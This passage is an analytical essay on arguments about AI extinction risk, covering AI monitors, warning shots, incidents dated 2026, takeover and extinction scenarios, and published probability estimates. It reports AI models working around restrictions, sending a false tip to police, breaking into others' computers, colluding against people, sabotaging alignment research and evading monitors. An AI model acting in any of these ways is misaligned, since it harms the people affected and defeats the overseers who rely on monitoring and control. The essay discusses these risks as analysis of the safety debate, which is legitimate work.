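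*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects to the idea of a single threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings greater rewards but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The review replies that experience with AI so far doesn't look like this, and that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning all those that worked. The complaint about omitted successes is fair, but experience so far proves little, because nobody on the ladder would have noticed anything wrong yet.

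Bensinger, like the MIRI researcher who answered Collier, thinks that research on today's AIs will help, but not enough. MacAskill replies that this makes the book's confidence even harder to justify, because if the research helps at all, someone has to explain how they know it will fall short, even with help from AIs and extra time. Bensinger asks why anyone would gamble everybody's lives on smooth progress. He notes that in 2018 Paul Christiano, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the gradual view, put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30 percent. Christiano later said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics might raise this to 50 percent, and then lost the bet. Bensinger has a good case for caution, but MacAskill is more convincing on whether near-certainty is justified, and neither argument refutes the other.

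### AIs guarding against AIs

By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AIs, and Kraus thinks they might help people resist it. Cheap, fast models could check a stronger model's memories, emails and outputs for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on humanity's side, so the AIs might make a deal with each other and leave people out. Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power between companies or governments wouldn't help if their AIs were willing to cooperate against everyone.

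Kraus answers that alignment wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent this. If ten AIs from different makers learned of a plot, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 89 percent. AIs with different strange goals would also have to trust each other to share what they gained. But if all ten were copies of one model, they might well all report the plot or all stay silent.

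The same applies to monitors. If each of five monitors misses one plot in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all five would miss only one in 100,000, but if they share a blind spot, they could all miss the same one in ten. Monitors can also pick up the mistakes of the AI they are watching. For example, Mythos 5 wrongly believed that nothing around it was real, and one of Anthropic's monitors accepted that belief.

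AIs might also help by doing alignment research, which Kraus calls perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, expects people and AIs that aren't superhuman to make "basically none" of the necessary progress if they are racing to build superintelligence. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says slightly superhuman AIs might be as stumped as people, sabotage the work, give confident wrong answers, or visibly fail to make progress. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

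Recent progress in mathematics doesn't contradict this, because a computer could check every line of the Riemann proof, and no such check exists for the claim that an AI will still be kind when it is powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that people can verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could go on solving famous problems for some time without helping much to ensure that a powerful AI stays kind. It could still do the parts of that work that people can check, such as finding security holes or building better tests.

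MacAskill also suggests making deals with misaligned AIs. An AI that dislikes risk might prefer a safe share of the world's resources to a dangerous attempt to take all of them. Suppose that 1 percent would satisfy it 80 percent as much as having everything, and that a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. It should then accept the 1 percent as long as its chance of winning is below 80 percent. Bensinger objects that the AI's chances would improve as it became more capable, and that it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for their own sake. Leaving people in charge could also be risky for the AI, since they might build a less cautious rival. A deal might therefore give people some time, but only until the AI's odds improved.

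### Warnings and what people do with them

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe". They don't expect a warning from a superintelligence, because people would already have lost by the time they noticed it. A weaker AI might cause a disaster, but then companies could blame the people who misused it, or argue that a smarter AI would have refused to help. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so early signs may look too small to matter.

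Yudkowsky and Soares give the Apollo 1 fire, which killed the crew in 1967, as an example of people using a warning well. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven missions they later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its makers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

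*Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* offers the *Titan* submersible as a closer match to AI. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors and told critics that it would have advance warning of any damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the hull, but nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. In June 2023 the *Titan* imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are useless to people who lack a theory for interpreting them.

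But some people did understand the danger. OceanGate's director of marine operations called the design unsafe in 2018, and the company fired him. Two months later, outside experts wrote to warn the company. An authority with the power to forbid the dives could have saved the passengers without a complete theory of carbon-fibre hulls. The *Titan* is therefore at least as good an argument for outside inspectors as for despair about measurement.

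Governments don't always act on warnings either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID killed millions, and that experts still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. That possibility might have led countries to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most such research was continuing in August 2025. Kraus thinks their claim that people respond badly to shocks would need a book of its own. One counterexample, from their own website, is aviation, where investigators have learned so much from plane crashes that fatal accidents in the United States are now extremely rare. But this took many crashes, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people would have no second chance after a disaster caused by a superintelligence.

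*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions a warning must meet to help, including being likely to happen and coming early enough for people to react. It considers AI-caused pandemics, military accidents and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning will bring an adequate response. Yudkowsky and Soares think preparation would improve the odds. They note that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. People who wanted to stop superintelligence could use a smaller AI disaster in the same way if they had a plan ready.

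Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Slow institutions would give people more time if an AI had to wait for a company to buy robots or for a regulator to approve them. They would give people little extra time against an AI that acted without permission, and they would also respond slowly to an attack.

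Resilience helps mainly by raising the level of ability an AI needs to win. Even if better security failed against a superintelligence, it could still stop a weaker AI like Sable, and people would then learn about the problem from one they could beat. Security still needs much improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website that regulators are struggling to close a hole in the American telephone network that lets foreign spies listen to officials.

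### The record of 2026

Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". In the Sable story, Sable-mini spends the same length of time raising money and recruiting helpers.

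Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The delay is worrying because a fairly weak model sent the tip, in plain words, to a public body. An AI trying to hide would presumably be harder to catch. But Anthropic found the case, published it and changed its practice, so people can learn from small failures when they survive them.

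Anthropic claimed that in July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed as a best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. In a separate report that month, METR described gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

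This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, unless something else keeps them safe. METR's review shows that in October 2026 the reviewers couldn't yet point to anything else they trusted to do that, though it doesn't rule out that something will.

The people closest to the newest models seem to have noticed the problem. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded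 that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

The Axios report is evidence that someone would see trouble coming, at least while tests still reveal it, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would stop. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would protect customers but leave fewer outsiders able to spot a problem. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable plans its escape during an internal test.

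Employees can refuse to work on a model, and a company can pause, as OpenAI did for two weeks, but a rival may carry on. Governments would need a way to slow every company at once, and would have to set it up before an emergency. MacAskill and Bensinger are closer on this than they might seem. MacAskill opposes the book's call for a global halt, but he wrote in reply to Bensinger that "the option to slow down AI development" would be extremely valuable, and he doesn't object to governments monitoring the chips that AI companies use.

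## Why extinction, and not only loss of control

An AI could take control of the world and still leave people alive. Human conquerors have usually let most of their subjects live. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument for their last premise, that everyone would then die.

Soares set out the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay he posted on LessWrong before the book. He asks what a superintelligence would do if it were completely indifferent to people. Between them, Soares and the readers who replied give three reasons it might end human life. People could threaten it, it could have other uses for their bodies and the resources they live on, or its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable.

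### People as a threat

People who have built one superintelligence could build another, so leaving them alive would be a risk to the first. Soares thinks humanity alone might stand no chance against it, but a second superintelligence could be a real problem. He also thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them forever while they try to evade its surveillance.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the surveillance would take few resources. He thinks an AI civilisation would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to each person. If one person's guards used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, guarding all 8.3 billion people would take 830 gigawatts, or roughly 4 percent of the energy people use now. The AI could also close the chip factories, and nobody could build a rival without chips.

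Paul Christiano, who also replied, thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, and that a very powerful AI would have almost nothing to fear from people. But a weak AI would still need people to run its power stations. The risk of an AI killing people to win a conflict would therefore be greatest once it had enough robots to do without them but was not yet strong enough to ignore them.

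### People as material

Yudkowsky once wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares adds that living things contain energy. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it, but warns that he hasn't checked this for years.

That is a small gain for an AI that plans to build for years. Human bodies would add very little. If each holds about 500 megajoules, together they hold as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 35 seconds. Soares would answer that an indifferent AI takes even a small gain when it has no reason not to. It also wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and the asteroids.

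The Sun and the land under people's crops would be worth more to an AI than people's bodies. Soares imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it, so people could die even if the AI had no use for anything on the planet.

### Heat

Christiano thinks an AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate as a side effect, and that this more ordinary danger is more likely and more important.

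Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount back into space. That is 6,000 times what people use, so energy use would match the absorbed sunlight after about thirteen doublings. The planet would have to get hotter to radiate the extra heat away. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C), so a rough formula for the new temperature in kelvin is 288 × (1 + P/120,000)^¼, where P is the added heat in terawatts.

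| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rough warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4°C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 20,500 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 68% | 40°C |
| 13 | 164,000 | 137% | 69°C |

The actual warming would be greater because hotter air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Most of the damage comes in the last few doublings, so an economy could look harmless until shortly before it ruined the harvests.

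Thirteen doublings of energy use would take about 455 years at 2 percent growth a year, but only about sixteen if energy use kept pace with Binder's fully automated economy, which doubles in about 1.2 years. The boiling oceans in the Sable story would come later, long after people had died. Even if none of the heat escaped, boiling the oceans away would take about a thousand years at 120,000 terawatts, or about one year if energy use doubled ten more times.

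This calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the ground, such as fusion power or sunlight beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, but they take up land, and enough of them would leave no room for farms. An AI could avoid the whole problem by stopping at eight doublings or moving its industry off the planet. Whether it would do so depends on how much it would have to give up and whether it had any reason to give that up.

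### The price of sparing people

The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible conclude that superintelligences with a whole solar system to use would leave the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same tiny share of Arnault's $170 billion fortune comes to about $77. Arnault could easily spare that, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to.

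Yudkowsky's comparison of an AI to Arnault is flawed, because giving $77 to everyone alive would cost Arnault about $640 billion, nearly four times what he has, whereas people would be asking an AI to spare only one Earth. But Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of the sun's light. It could use that light for many other things, and unless it cares about people, it has no reason to prefer the Earth to any of them.

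Christiano also thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but he draws a different conclusion. He guesses that keeping the Earth fit for people while it expanded would probably delay the AI by about a month, rather than a year. He puts the total loss from sparing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have. The fraction is so small because the AI could go on to use other stars for billions of years, and a month's delay would put only a little of the universe beyond its reach.

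Keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very faint wish to do so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would give up much more than that to protect the environment, to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they don't believe in. A faint wish for people to be dead would be just as decisive. He therefore thinks Soares should have asked in his essay whether an AI would care about people at all, instead of focusing on resources.

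### Caring a little

Soares briefly answered that question. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, if the caring has to last as the AI becomes far more capable and thinks its values over. Christiano considers this wildly overconfident. He can think of many ways for a mind to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, and says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules them all out.

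Yudkowsky and Soares's view of AI goals gives Christiano some support. An AI with many strange preferences is more likely to have at least one that favours the survival of living people, but it is also more likely to have some that are bad for people, such as Mink's taste for artificial chat partners.

In his better reply, Soares grants that an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans. But he argues that it might preserve an improved copy of humanity and discard the original. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature a great deal. Soares doesn't count being replaced by a copy as survival, and most people would agree with him.

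A reader who commented on the essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might avoid this problem by learning to respect boundaries, just as someone can leave a wasps' nest alone without wanting more wasps. The AI would not want to create or improve people, but it would leave those who already exist in peace. This seems plausible, but the break-ins of 2026 are a reason for doubt, since Claude Mythos 5 kept finding reasons why other people's computers weren't off limits.

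The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that the nicer people are to animals, the easier it is to hope that a superintelligence would be nice to people, although he adds that this hope may not be realistic. The way people treat animals is mixed evidence for it. Most people would rather orangutans survived, but orangutans are still dying out because the people who clear the forests have more pressing aims.

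An AI could have the same failing. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lists three ways people might die even if an AI cared slightly about them.

- The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would cost it about 0.4 percent of what it wanted, which is four million times as much as a billionth.

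- Several AIs might be racing each other for resources. A month lost could then mean losing most of the prize to a rival, even if all of them would have preferred to spare people. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

- The AI might never get round to it. Human organisations almost never do a good job of very cheap, very minor tasks that have nothing to do with their main work.

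In his replies, Soares conceded that he hadn't thought much about whether humanity might get a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo, and that he wasn't arguing with high confidence that it wouldn't. He thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the galaxies. He argued that if they probably won't all die, nobody should tell them they will, just as climate activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will kill everyone. Soares answered that his essay was only about AIs that are completely indifferent, and that every plausible future he could see involved something he would call death. Shulman's objection applies even more strongly to a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Soares may be right about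 what happens to people under an indifferent AI, but he didn't argue in any depth that the AI would be indifferent.

### Trade and insurance

An AI that felt nothing for people might still find them useful. Some optimists argue this from comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Suppose a robot can make 100 chips or 100 baskets in a day, and a person can make one chip or ten baskets. The robot is better at both, but it gives up one chip for every basket it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the person makes ten baskets and sells them to the robot for half a chip each, he ends the day with five chips instead of the one he could have made himself. The robot gets ten baskets for five chips, when making them itself would have meant making ten fewer chips.

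Both sides gain from trade, however much better the robot is, as long as they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the person can live on his share. Nobody would pay him more than ten chips for the baskets, because above that price the robot would make them itself. If the land and energy that feed him for a day could produce twenty chips, an AI can outbid him for that land and energy. Horses were in this position when cars arrived. They could still pull carts, but their work no longer covered the cost of their hay, and Europe now has about 90 percent fewer horses than in 1890.

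The principle also shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than robbery. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Laws and property rights could prevent this, and people who owned land might live on the rent, but people couldn't enforce those rights after a takeover. Having several AIs instead of one might not help either. Another commenter on Soares's essay compares them to colonial powers, which constantly fought each other and still conquered everybody else.

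An AI could also have reason to keep people alive as insurance. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens or their AIs, who might be more willing to deal with it if it had treated its makers well. They might even buy living humans from it. Christiano adds that somebody could test an AI in a simulation where it seems to have won, and reward it for being kind. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of such a test, with a reward worth one percent of everything it wants. On average, kindness would then gain it one hundred-millionth of everything it wants, at least ten times what Christiano thinks it would give up by being kind.

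These ideas are less far-fetched than they sound, because keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even remote possibilities matter. But they are still a poor reason to expect humans to survive. Mythos 5 also thought it was in a simulation, and it took this as permission to carry on with what it was doing. An AI that wanted something to sell to aliens could store recordings of human brains, which Soares thinks is plausible, without keeping the people alive.

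### The RAND study

An AI that did want everybody dead might find it hard to kill them all. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined how an AI might cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, but not whether it would try.

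Nuclear weapons did not meet the test for causing human extinction. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too spread out for the warheads to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even if they set fire to the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to that share of the people it reached. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames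 to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. Other industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat, although they found it unclear how much an AI would add. They also noted that somebody could combine the methods, and that a small group of survivors might die in the next natural disaster.

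In every case the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after humans were gone. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with this aim and these abilities, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

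The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to three methods that people already know. It also thought RAND had the order of events wrong, since conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to win. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in this way could then kill everyone by any means, over as long a period as it liked.

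The Dutch example proves less than the Observatory wants, because the occupation lasted five years and nearly all of the nine million people survived it. But the objection about timing is good. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction isn't plausible unless somebody intends it, partly because an AI making dangerous gases on a huge scale would have to hide this from people who could stop it. After a takeover, nobody could stop it, and waste heat could kill people even if the AI never aimed at extinction. The study is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could wipe everyone out while people still controlled the world's armies and factories, but it has much less bearing on what would happen after they lost that control.

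### How many would die

Greenblatt has tried to estimate how many people would die in that later period. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, and guesses that about half of all living people would die on average, with roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction within 300 years. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
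|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industry has not already killed everyone. Failed takeover attempts could kill people, as could the one that succeeds. Greenblatt thinks an AI barely strong enough to win would probably kill more people than a very powerful one, but that some AIs might spare people because they still needed human allies.

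His figure for industry starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they care a little or because somebody else would reward them for it. He allows about a 15 percent chance that this motive isn't enough, which leaves about a 72 percent chance that people are protected. A reader who commented on the notes accepts the reasoning but can't put the chance of a slight motive above 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the chance that people are protected falls to about 13 percent. Nobody has any data on the chance of a slight motive, so two people can agree on nearly everything else and still reach opposite conclusions.

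Greenblatt has also revised his estimates. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first put the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about one in three, and later cut the chance that at least 99 percent of people would die to about one in five. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at around 50 percent. Neither thinks the differences between these estimates matter much for deciding what to do, since all of these risks are far too high.

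Survival might not be pleasant. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he counts as death unless they would agree to it.

### Other people's odds

People who work on AI often give their "p(doom)", a rough probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several of these figures and warns that "doom" means extinction to some people, but the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a figure himself, says anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

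In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then warned of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years, while saying that the company was trying its best.

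| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Forecasters, according to Vermeer | Often 0–10% | Extinction | 2100 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | About 25% | Extinction, if AIs take over | Within 300 years of the takeover |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | Billions of deaths, if AIs take over | Not stated |
| Will MacAskill | 1–40% | Takeover | Not stated |
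| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

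Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is fair, but her article gets his time frame wrong. She quotes Hubinger's words, "within the next decade", and then describes his estimate as the chance of destruction by 2030, which is six years too early.

The period a forecast covers makes a large difference. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade, it would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. A forecaster who says 10 percent by 2100 therefore disagrees strongly with Hubinger, who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade. Whether the forecast is for takeover or extinction matters as much. If only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, Hubinger's figure implies at least a 40 percent chance of a takeover within the decade. Someone certain of a takeover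 would then put extinction at 25 percent, far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

Gowers read their book within a day and found it better than he had expected, but he is too uncertain to argue for any particular view. He notes that people in some circles don't consider a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years extreme. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. He writes that if they lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average.
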